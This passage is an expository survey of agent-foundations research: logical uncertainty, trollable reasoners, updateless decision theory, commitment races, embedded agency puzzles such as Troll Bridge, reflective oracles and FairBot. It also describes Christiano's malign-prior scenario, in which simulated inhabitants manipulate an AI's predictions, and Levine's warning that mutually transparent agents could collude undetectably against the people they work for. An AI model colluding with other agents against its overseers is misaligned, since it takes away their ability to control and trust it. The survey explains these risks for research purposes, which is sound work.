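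Vanessa Kosoy, who was developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, described how an impractical algorithm might still help. Researchers had proved that simple forms of Q-learning eventually find the best policy. They had no such proof for deep Q-learning, the practical version that uses neural networks, but its designers modelled it on the simple one. Alignment researchers might likewise prove that a slow algorithm is aligned, then argue less formally that a practical one resembles it closely enough. Shah was more optimistic about this plan because it was about the AI that people would eventually build. He still could not see how most of MIRI's work would contribute to it, and critics raised a version of that objection again in 2025.

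## From 2016: What to believe about computations before running them

An agent may have to act on a guess about the output of a program it hasn't run. Solomonoff's weights, which favour shorter programs, are beliefs about which program is generating the data, and the agent would still have to run each program to find out what it predicts. A bounded agent therefore also needs a prior over computations, meaning beliefs about the outputs of programs it hasn't run.

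Most agents gradually correct a bad prior through observation and calculation. An updateless agent keeps using its original prior to choose its responses even after it has learned better, so a flaw in that prior affects its choices permanently. Logical induction was little help with this problem because it allows almost any initial beliefs.

### Priors that no program can compute

In 2013, Hutter and his co-authors defined a prior meant to let a reasoner learn general laws from instances. One of their conditions, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, is that the probability that every number has some property must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it. A reasoner who was certain of every case of Goldbach's conjecture would therefore have to be certain of the conjecture.

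Sawin and Demski showed that if a computer program revises its probabilities forever and comes to believe every true claim of the form "every number passes this test", where a computer can carry out the test, then its probability for some true claim of the form "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes this test" will go to zero. Goldbach's conjecture has the first form, and the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes has the second. Logical induction avoids this problem because it doesn't require believing every true claim of the first form. A logical inductor stays somewhat unsure forever of any sentence the axioms don't settle.

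Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) showed in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that a reasoner that satisfies Gaifman's condition and is certain of the theorems of Peano arithmetic must give every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1 and every false one a probability of 0. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them either.

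They then dropped Gaifman's condition and asked only that probabilities add up properly and that every theorem get probability 1. No program can meet even these conditions. A program that could compute such probabilities could also go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a list while keeping the probability that the whole list is true above zero. The finished list would be a consistent set of axioms that settled every question in arithmetic, and Gödel proved that no program can generate one.

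A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right probability, but nobody watching can tell how far off the current guess is, or whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues write that for finite beings, "a miss here is as good as a mile". A logical inductor's prices approach probabilities of this kind.

None of this work is about AI safety, but it rules out writing down the ideal prior once and building systems that approximate it to a known accuracy. Mercier and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that a reasoner who has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B. Such a reasoner doesn't need to know the theorems in advance and can treat each proof as evidence, updating by Bayes' rule. Demski had tried something similar ten years earlier and found a serious problem.

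### Misleading a mathematician with true proofs

Suppose a reasoner gives two unproved sentences, A and B, a probability of 0.5 each and sees no connection between them. It therefore gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four cases: both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. It then sees a valid proof that A implies B, which rules out the case in which only A is true. A is true in one of the three remaining cases, so its probability falls to 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.

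The odds on A were 1 to 1 and are now 1 to 2. If the reasoner then sees a proof that A implies another sentence to which it also assigns probability 1/2, the odds halve again and the probability of A falls to 1/5. After ten such proofs in total, the odds are 1 to 1,024. The reasoner is now more than 99.9% sure that A is false, even though every proof it saw was correct and A may well be true.

Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) shows that there is always another such proof. The person choosing the proofs, whom Demski calls a troll, looks for a theorem B that the reasoner considers at most 50% likely given A. Because B is a theorem, every statement implies it, so "A implies B" has a proof. The troll shows the reasoner this proof but not the proof of B itself.

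Such a B must exist if the reasoner's probabilities are computable. Otherwise, conditional on A, the reasoner would give every theorem a probability above one half, and therefore every refutable sentence a probability below one half. A program could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing these probabilities, and logicians have shown that no program can do this. To raise the probability of A, the troll proves that the negation of A implies surprising theorems. By alternating, it can make some probabilities swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. Demski credits the version in which the reasoner updates directly on theorems mainly to Garrabrant.

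Something similar happens to human mathematicians. Demski notes that people may come to doubt the axiom of choice when they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, by which one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the size of the original. That seems a reasonable reaction to one surprising consequence, but less so if somebody has picked out only the surprising ones.

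An agent with this weakness could be steered by a rival that knows more mathematics. Demski worried more that the agent would do this to itself, because its own search for proofs might turn up misleading ones first. Giving up Bayesian updating is not easy either. Demski had argued that an agent that revises its mathematical beliefs in any other way will want to rewrite itself, because its earlier self would not endorse the revisions. The designer apparently has to accept either an agent open to manipulation or one with a reason to change its own design.

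In a discussion at MIRI, someone proposed that the reasoner should consider where its evidence comes from. A person who sees only red balls come out of a ball pit will draw different conclusions depending on whether the balls come out at random or somebody is choosing them. A reasoner who expects a troll to produce evidence against A could discount that evidence in the same way. The follow-up post *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches an argument that manipulation is still fairly easy, because the troll can use many weaker proofs instead of finding ones that halve the odds.

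### A prior that resists trolling, and its price

The remark about sources also helped limit what a troll can do. In January 2018 Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at MIRI, found a prior whose probabilities a troll can move only within limits, which Demski presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Eisenstat's reasoner assumes that nature announces sentences one at a time. Nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence some chance, and skips any that contradicts the earlier ones by the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". The probability of a sentence is the probability that nature will eventually announce it.

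When somebody proves a sentence, the reasoner updates on the fact that this sentence came up at this point in the sequence. If A has a 1% chance in the lottery and nothing so far has settled it, the probability that A is announced next is at least 1%. The probability that A is true therefore can't fall below 1%, however many awkward consequences the troll has proved. In the same way, the chance of drawing the negation of A sets a ceiling on A's probability.

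The reasoner's beliefs also converge to the same limit whatever the order of the proofs. If the reasoner is eventually shown every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its beliefs in the limit are fully coherent. At any earlier time, a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. This doesn't conflict with the 2026 result, because the reasoner isn't certain of theorems it hasn't yet been shown.

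The protection is weak for most sentences. The chances in the lottery add up to 1, so at most a hundred sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version, pointed out that a troll can still swing the probabilities of all the others between about 1% and 99%. The same reader thought it unnatural to protect a few members of an infinite family of very similar sentences but not the rest.

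According to another comment, the reasoner still expects the next proof to come from the lottery even after a long run of proofs that the troll obviously selected. The construction also doesn't make it learn from frequencies, so it has no particular tendency to settle on ten cents for the pi ticket. As one commenter put it, the aim was to make the prior "non-trollable, rather than good". Demski still regarded logical induction, which also resists trolls, as the best theory of logical uncertainty. But it isn't Bayesian, and it has no prior for an updateless agent to return to.

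### How much mathematics should an updateless agent ignore?

Garrabrant explained why this matters in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, posted in April 2017. In his example, an agent can take $5 or $10. The agent knows whether a certain bit is 0 or 1, but a much more powerful predictor does not, and considers the two values equally likely. If the bit is 1 and the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0, the agent gets a large extra reward, say $100.

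The best policy is to take $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1, which earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = $57.50 on average. An agent that uses what it knows takes the $10 every time and earns only $10, because no reward is on offer when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 the agent can't affect what it would have done otherwise. Garrabrant compares the best policy to keeping a secret. People who want to be able to hide things must sometimes act cagily when they have nothing to hide, as poker players often do.

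The failure he had in mind is instability. Before the agent learns the bit, it would like to bind itself to taking the $5 if the bit turns out to be 0. Its decision theory won't do that, so the agent has a reason to replace the theory, with all the risks of self-modification. If the bit were an ordinary coin toss, UDT would solve the problem by going back to the prior. Garrabrant knew of no way to do this with a logical inductor. *Universal Inductors*, an earlier attempt, had not worked for this purpose.

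In October 2017 he gave a deeper reason for the difficulty in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. An agent that is updateless only about observations can choose at the start how to respond to each one, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. But an agent that is updateless about mathematics can't write such a list, because its later selves will know mathematics that it can't yet follow. It has to leave them a program smarter than itself and hope that the program serves its purposes. The post groups this with the problem people face in directing an AI more capable than they are. If so, the agent has the alignment problem with respect to its own future, and a solution to one problem might help with the other.

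Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from late 2017, offers a workaround. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses those early beliefs to choose a policy, which tells it how to use the better beliefs it will have after thinking longer. In the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent will pay if it chooses its policy before it can work out the digit.

It is hard to decide how long the agent should think before it fixes its policy. If it thinks for an hour, it may already know the digit, and then it refuses to pay. If it thinks for only a second, it will keep its commitments about much easier digits too, but it will choose a policy for its whole future using beliefs hardly better than noise. Some problems require the agent to know almost nothing when it chooses. In one of Demski's cases, a creator runs an agent only after checking that it would plant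 flowers, which is a chore. The agent will see a reason to plant them only if it chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists.

Demski called the method "a dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about when to stop. One commenter warned that an AI that ignores too little mathematics will miss chances to cooperate. The commenter also warned that ignoring too much could lead an AI to hand over control to beings that we think do not exist, as in Dai's story of the paperclip agent that gives up its universe to honour a deal about a digit of pi. The commenter wanted the AI to respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore. That would be sensible if people had settled intuitions, but the long dispute over whether to pay for a known digit suggests that they don't.

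By 2019 Demski had become more pessimistic. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* he argues that thinking longer is a kind of updating, so a theory built on not updating offers no natural rule for when to stop thinking. An agent's early beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent would know to keep thinking. Logical induction does not guarantee even this. Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, and was uncomfortable treating mathematics so differently.

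### Commitment races

The problem gets worse when two such agents meet. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. According to Demski, an updateless agent always wants to be able to move first in this way. This works well against an agent that just responds to what it sees. But two updateless agents end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision", because each will try to settle on a policy before learning anything about the other.

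Daniel Kokotajlo named the problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs) that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than is allowed by the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from a deal. The other uses a different formula. If the first AGI's formula entitles it to 60% of the gains and the second's entitles it to 50%, then when they meet years later, each will treat a demand the other considers fair as bullying, and neither will be able to back down.

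Kokotajlo worried that even an AI with good values might commit itself too early and end up in ruinous conflicts, leaving people worse off than if the AI had cared only about paperclips. He wasn't certain that this was a big problem. But he argued that even a clever AI might not see the danger and wait, because the pressure to commit comes before it has done its best thinking. Anyone who is still thinking can be beaten by someone who has stopped thinking and committed. To the objection that people rarely get into such fights, he replied that people cannot bind themselves by editing their own code.

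The race also requires each side to be able to work out what the other has committed to or will commit to. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, at first argued that a superintelligence could escape the race by refusing to simulate its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop slightly overlapping demands from escalating into disaster.

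*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers an agent that has already committed itself and then thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to it. Its prior gave that possibility no probability, so a strictly updateless agent would carry on as if it had not had the thought. Commitment races might push early AGIs into this position. The paper proposes that the agent revise its prior to include the new possibility, as if it had been there from the start, and then work out which policy would have been best under the revised prior. The agent still doesn't update on ordinary evidence.

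Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, took up the idea with a case in which Omega repeatedly asks for money over the same coin toss. With the stakes used earlier, each payment has an expected value of $45 under the prior, so a strictly updateless agent keeps paying. After a thousand visits, it is $10,000 poorer in the only world it will ever see. An open-minded agent may change some of its probabilities between visits. The difficulty is distinguishing open-minded changes from the updating that the theory was supposed to avoid.

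Martín Soto argued in 2024 that there are good reasons nobody has a satisfactory version of updatelessness. An agent can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. Adding more stages between the early agent and the late one only moves the problem to a different stage. When he and Demski built logical learning into their framework, the choice of what to update on remained a free parameter. Soto thought it less likely than not that most superintelligences would arrive at the same high level of updatelessness and so coordinate easily with one another.

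Yudkowsky disagreed. He thinks an updateless agent has no need to fear information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. This is a good answer when the earlier self could have formed a view about every possible discovery. But in mathematics, as Garrabrant described in 2017, the earlier self doesn't understand what the later one will discover. Soto's conclusion is also fairly mild in practice. He thought that if builders saw a young AI about to make a naive commitment, they could teach it some facts that are very probably safe to know, without needing a general theory.

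### Agents inside the hypotheses

In 2016 Christiano described how a prior could be dangerous even for an agent that updates normally. Suppose an AI uses Solomonoff's method to predict what its camera will show next, and acts on the predictions. Some of the programs it considers simulate whole universes. A few very short ones, with simple laws of physics, might produce universes in which intelligent life evolves.

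Christiano asked what these inhabitants might do if they worked out that somebody elsewhere was using Solomonoff's method to make important decisions. They could pick a conspicuous place in their own universe, where a short program would be likely to read, and write there what the AI's camera is going to record. The program that simulates their universe and reads out that place would then predict the camera perfectly. They could keep its predictions accurate for years, then write a false one when it would make the AI do something they wanted. A long record of accurate predictions would not protect the AI, because the correct hypothesis and the manipulated one would have made the same predictions until then.

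The hostile hypothesis matters only if it has enough weight, and Christiano argued that it might have more than the honest one. The honest hypothesis has to describe our laws of physics and then say where in our universe the camera is, which could take many bits. The inhabitants' program doesn't have to specify the camera's location, because they can find it by reasoning about which data streams matter to powerful decision-makers. If this makes their program 50 bits shorter, it starts with 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times the weight of the honest hypothesis. Alignment would then fail completely even for an AI with perfectly good goals, because it would be acting on predictions written by the inhabitants.

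Critics have questioned the counting. The inhabitants have to guess which place in their universe anybody would read, and they have to divide their attention among all the decision-makers they might influence. Both reduce the weight they get. There is no agreed way to estimate these reductions, and the conclusion can go either way depending on their size.

No real computer could run a hypothesis that contains a civilisation. A designer could build this limit into the prior by penalising programs that take a long time to run. That would make the hostile hypothesis much less probable, but it would penalise an accurate simulation of our own universe just as much. A bounded reasoner would then have to choose among fast shortcuts to computations it can't finish, and how to weigh those shortcuts is the question that a prior over computations was supposed to answer.

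In 2021, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed a different defence, for an AI that learns by imitating a person. The AI tracks its most probable hypotheses and asks the person what to do whenever they disagree. A hostile hypothesis can cause harm only when it disagrees with the honest one, so the AI would ask at that point, and the person's answer would expose the hostile hypothesis. This works as long as the AI is tracking the honest hypothesis. The more probable the hostile hypotheses are relative to the honest one, the more hypotheses the AI has to track, and the more often it may have to ask.

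Logical induction may have a version of this problem, with traders in place of hypotheses. Garrabrant's April 2017 post describes a trader that starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that a good action would turn out badly, and the bet is cancelled if the agent doesn't take the action. The agent sees the resulting price and avoids the action, so the trader loses no money. When a reader asked whether such a contrived trader was a fair test, a commenter replied that such worst cases probably do correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, citing Christiano's argument as part of the reason.

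### One set of beliefs about physics and computation

Vanessa Kosoy traced the problem with Solomonoff's method to the fact that its hypotheses are about the agent's own inputs. A hypothesis about physics therefore has to include a rule for finding the agent's camera in the physical world, and this rule adds the extra bits. In 2021 Kosoy published a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which doesn't need the rule.

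"Infra-Bayesian" refers to a way of handling worlds too big to model. While an ordinary hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything, an infra-Bayesian one can specify, for example, that every second digit in a sequence is 0 without assigning probabilities to the others. Formally, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the action with the best result under the worst distribution in the set. An embedded agent can hold correct partial hypotheses of this kind.

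The "physicalism" comes from the hypotheses, each of which is a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of all programs, and so can include links between the two. For example, the displays of Yudkowsky's two calculators both depend on the same product. Kosoy uses links like this to define when a universe runs a program. Roughly, some physical fact has to depend on the program's output. The agent can then locate itself by considering which universes run its own code, without needing a separate rule. Its goals also concern which programs the universe runs and what they output, rather than what its camera sees.

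Kosoy thinks this removes the advantage of Christiano's hostile hypotheses, because the honest hypothesis is no longer penalized for having to specify a camera's location. The theory also gives the agent a way to define logical counterfactuals about its own output. Kosoy later used it as the basis for an alignment proposal in which an AI looks for the agents whose actions brought it into existence, infers what they want and helps them get it.

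The theory is far from anything a computer could run, because it involves beliefs about the outputs of every program. Someone also still has to choose the prior over its hypotheses, although this choice is less demanding when a hypothesis can leave most computations open. The strangest consequence is that the mathematics only works if the agent never counts it as a loss when the universe runs one more computation. If a mind is a computation, such an agent could value a happy life, but it could not want to prevent a miserable one for the sake of the person living it. Kosoy acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with what people care about.

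## From 2018: Agents that must predict themselves and each other

When an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its own next action is among the facts it has not yet worked out. *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first published as a series of illustrated posts in 2018, centers on the difference between two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head and compare the results of every sequence of presses. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

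Emmy is an embedded agent, so she cannot hold a complete model of her world. She is part of that world and has no function that takes her action as an input. She will take exactly one action, which depends on how she is built. It is hard to say what it means for her to choose the best action when she will not take any of the others. AIXI is a precise account of Alexei, and Demski and Garrabrant want an equally precise account of Emmy.

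### Five dollars or ten

Suppose a program A can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. Its world is a second program, U, which returns 5 if A returns 5 and 10 if A returns 10. A has the source code of both programs. It searches at length for proofs of sentences of the form "if A returns 5 then U returns x, and if A returns 10 then U returns y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

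If A searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A returns 5 then U returns 5, and if A returns 10 then U returns 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A will find it and, because 5 is more than 0, return 5.
2. U then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because A does not return 10, and a false statement implies anything.
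3. So if P has a proof, P is true. A's theory can prove this, since the argument uses only the two source codes.
4. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this about P also proves P. So the proof exists, and A finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The logic is sound, and P is true, but only because A takes the $5. A's theory can also prove that U returns 10 if A returns 10. The two results don't conflict, because together they imply only that A will not return 10. The mistake is to use the "if" of logic to compare actions. Searching longer makes the result worse, since A would have taken the $10 if it had stopped early.

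A's design treats the two actions differently, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. An agent that treated them alike would act on the shortest proof it could find about what both actions yield. In this tiny world, that agent takes the $10. But a non-spurious proof has to follow how the world works, so it gets longer as the world gets harder to predict, while a spurious proof barely grows. In a complicated world, the spurious proof may be shorter.

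The problem remains even if, as a common reply goes, no real agent is certain of its own actions because a cosmic ray might always flip a bit in its hardware. Suppose an agent would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It correctly believes that if it went right, it would be malfunctioning and about to do other foolish things, so it goes left even if the right-hand path is better. Every probability in this example is well defined, and the agent never sees evidence that it is making a mistake.

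### A troll under the bridge

One repair prevents the agent from proving what it will do. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action. If A followed this rule, a proof of P would lead to a proof that A does not return 10, and A would then return 10. The spurious proof therefore fails at step 1.

Sam Eisenstat found a case in which the chicken rule causes similar trouble. He first described it abstractly in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, and Demski retold it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge and 0 for going through the stream instead. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will lose 10 points.

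In the version for agents that use probabilities, the agent is certain of whatever its theory proves. If it gives crossing a probability of zero, the chicken rule makes it cross. If it gives not crossing a probability of zero, it stays off the bridge. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected utility. The troll counts only the chicken rule as a "dumb reason" for crossing, and that rule should apply only if the agent's theory is inconsistent. The agent can't rule out inconsistency, but if it puts the risk at 1%, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 points.

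It stays off the bridge all the same. Let Q be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q has a proof. The agent then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from the stream.
2. If it crosses anyway, expected utility cannot be the reason, so the chicken rule must be. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
3. So if Q has a proof, Q is true, and by Löb's theorem Q has a proof.

The agent is now certain that crossing means disaster, however unlikely it thinks an inconsistency is. It would stay off the bridge even if the explosion lowered its score by only a millionth of a point. Demski can excuse this in an agent that acts only on proofs, because it has no way to weigh risks. But this agent uses probabilities and still fails to weigh the risks as it should.

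One reader defended the reasoning as sane. If the agent crosses, the reader argued, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own theory is consistent. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski replied with an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out what a surprising move leads to before calling it foolish. A player who instead argues that only a fool would make the move, and that a fool would then bungle the rest of the game, will reject winning moves that look foolish only because the player rejects them. The reader's defence applies to an agent that needs a proof before it will cross, but not to one that could cross as a calculated risk.

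### Trying things at random

The agent could also experiment. If it acts at random 1% of the time, it will sometimes take the $10 and find out that it gets $10. Many systems trained by reward explore like this. The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about what would happen when it isn't exploring.

By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might go well for the agent, because nobody could have predicted it and the interviewer may not think a one-off anomaly is worth punishing. But if the agent steals as a policy, the interviewer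 can see that in its code and will not hire it.

The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Suppose both copies normally cooperate, but each sometimes makes a random move, independently of the other. When one defects at random, the other is almost always cooperating, so the defector gets $3 instead of $2. Both learn to defect and end up with $1 each. After that, a copy that cooperates at random gets nothing, so neither switches back.

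Exploration does not get the agent across the bridge either, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a dumb reason, so the same proof still works. According to Demski, an exploring agent that uses logical induction might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 points each time, then find the proof and stop.

Demski describes a catch-22 in which the chicken rule keeps agents from falling for spurious proofs but also makes them refuse to cross the bridge. An agent would cross without trouble if it had a separate account of what its actions lead to and never reasoned from "I cross" to "my theory is inconsistent". But somebody has to supply that account, which amounts to the theory of logical counterfactuals that Yudkowsky and Dai lacked in 2009.

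### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Prediction is even harder when the agent being predicted is also trying to predict the predictor. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes.

Game theorists usually answer with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to switch. Here, both players choose at random with equal odds. But the equilibrium doesn't explain how players who start out uncertain about each other would reach it. To learn by Bayes' rule, each must start by giving some probability to the strategy the other is using. Yet the best reply to a set of beliefs tends to be a strategy that had no probability under those beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer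 raised this "grain of truth" problem in 1993, and for two decades researchers could solve it only for small classes of strategies.

In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proposed *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. An ordinary oracle can't handle questions about programs that consult it, because such a program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle takes questions of the form "is this program more likely than p to output heads?" It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to output heads, then outputs tails on a yes and heads on a no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs heads exactly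 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses such an oracle to define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the class. When players repeat a known game and learn by Bayes' rule within this class, they eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. With a variant that explores more, each player's strategy becomes nearly a best reply to the others, even if the players don't initially know the game or that anyone else is playing.

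These results have two limitations. First, no program can serve as a reflective oracle. For some of these oracles, a program can produce answers that eventually settle on the right ones, but nobody can tell when they have settled. The ideal prior over arithmetic had the same problem. Second, the players must share one oracle, since different oracles can resolve the same paradox differently. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

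Demski and Garrabrant add that agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, and so know every consequence of their beliefs. The oracle removes the paradoxes of self-prediction by replacing the agent's ignorance with real randomness. The oracle doesn't help an agent that is unsure what a program will do because it hasn't had time to run it.

### Universal agents that predict their own actions

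AIXI predicts what it will see but not what it will do. The obvious fix is to have it predict a single sequence containing both its observations and its actions. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined that assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using a world in which every observation repeats the agent's last action, a rule a person would spot at once. For some sequences of actions, the modified predictor never reliably assigns high probability to the rule. But those sequences are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn this world and every other deterministic one.

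For an agent with a reflective oracle, its own actions are no harder to predict than anything else. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them, and it always plans to behave properly. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn to stay out of them.

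Such an agent can also trust itself too little. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but it may never jump in because it isn't sure it will choose to swim once it is in the water. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent confident enough in its own future choices would do nearly as well as possible, but has since marked the proof as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. The same mistake occurs in the five-and-ten problem, but here it arises without any search for proofs.

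If this agent read its own source code, it would presumably become almost certain of its next action. It never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so its conditional probabilities stay defined. It is an open question what it would come to believe about the alternatives as their probabilities shrink towards zero.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a Google team that includes Hutter, applies self-prediction to groups of agents. The agents' prior gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe whose agents resemble one another takes fewer bits to describe, since part of one agent's description can be reused for the others. This leads each agent to treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, and so to cooperate with a copy of itself. The paper points out that current AI agents built on large pretrained models use one model to predict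 both actions and observations, as the paper's agents do.

All of this still assumes unlimited computation, though Wyeth and Hutter note that the reflective version of AIXI has an "anytime" algorithm, which can be stopped at any point to give an answer and does better the longer it runs. In August 2026 Wyeth posted another anytime algorithm, for combining all computable predictors. But he no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited computing power, because AIXI would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. He is not much more hopeful about theories that put probabilities on unfinished computations, because the best of them are exponentially slow.

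### Programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that play one round of the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. The simplest cooperative one, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It can't be exploited, but it will defect against a program that differs from it only in spacing.

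FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and others proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be stuck waiting for a proof about the other. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot finds it and cooperates, so φ is true. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof. The argument has the same form as the one that costs A its $10, but here the self-fulfilling belief is a good one to have. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as arithmetic proves only truths about such programs.

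A real program can't search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch analysed FairBots that check only proofs up to some length, and argued that two of them cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine lists finding an explicit limit as an open problem. Other researchers prefer simulation to proof. A program might cooperate outright 5% of the time, and otherwise simulate its opponent playing against it and copy the opponent's move. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 nested simulations on average.

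Levine warns that agents this transparent to one another could also collude against the people they work for, in ways that people could neither match nor detect. He also notes that FairBot either finds a proof within its budget or doesn't, but an agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about it before finding a proof. He suggests logical induction as one way to get that confidence.

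Even if the agent can confidently predict the other program's move, it also needs to know how that move depends on its own, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other program does. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent should cooperate only if, whichever move it makes, the other program is more than 75% likely to make the same one. But the agent will make only one move, and its belief about what would happen if it made the other can be wrong in the same ways as A's belief about the $10. Logical induction also guarantees good probabilities only in the long run, and the agent may play this opponent only once.

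### What remains without proof search

Demski and Garrabrant study agents that know their own actions because such agents expose a gap in the theory of choice, even in a world where everything is known and the only task is to pick $10 over $5. They do not predict that advanced AI will fail to take the $10. People make this choice easily. Someone sure of taking the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, and this odd prediction does no harm, but nobody has yet spelled out what people are doing right.

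Demski also claims little practical importance for the troll problem. He calls an ordinary system trained by reward a "non-example" of the problem. Such a system may learn to avoid the bridge after a few explosions, but if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, it will keep crossing. He can imagine the puzzle mattering to human survival if alien superintelligences set out to trick an AI, but says this is not high on his list of concerns. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Wyeth questions how researchers in this tradition use that phrase to argue for delaying AI until certain mathematics is finished. The puzzles alone are a weak basis for such a delay, because they show that some formal theories of choice are wrong, and nobody builds AI agents by implementing those theories.

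A milder form of the five-and-ten problem does affect trained systems. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi 2026) studies an agent that plans with a learned model of its world. Training rewards the model for accuracy only in situations that came up, so even a model with a perfect score can predict anything about an action that nobody took. Suwandi proves that the errors can be very large in worlds that are both rare in training and reached through rarely tried actions. In the worst case, the errors double with each extra bit needed to describe the world. If the model is too optimistic about an untried action, the planner will favor it and may discover the error, but if the model is too pessimistic, the agent will avoid the action, as A avoids the $10, and never discover the error.

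Engineers can fix much of this without a theory of logical counterfactuals, by training on a wider range of actions. But such training is a form of exploration, and it misleads an agent whenever others respond to its policy as well as to its individual actions, as the interviewer did with the security guard. AI agents will often be in that position because they are easy to copy and inspect.

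## From 2022: Estimating a known network's behaviour without running it

Engineers can read every weight in a neural network they have trained, and the weights and an input together determine the output. The engineers therefore have all the information they need to work out how often the network will do something disastrous on a given range of inputs. But they can't do so, because there are far too many inputs to try. They are like the person who has the complete plans of the Rube Goldberg machine but can't follow the chain. Here the human overseer is logically uncertain, whether or not the AI is.

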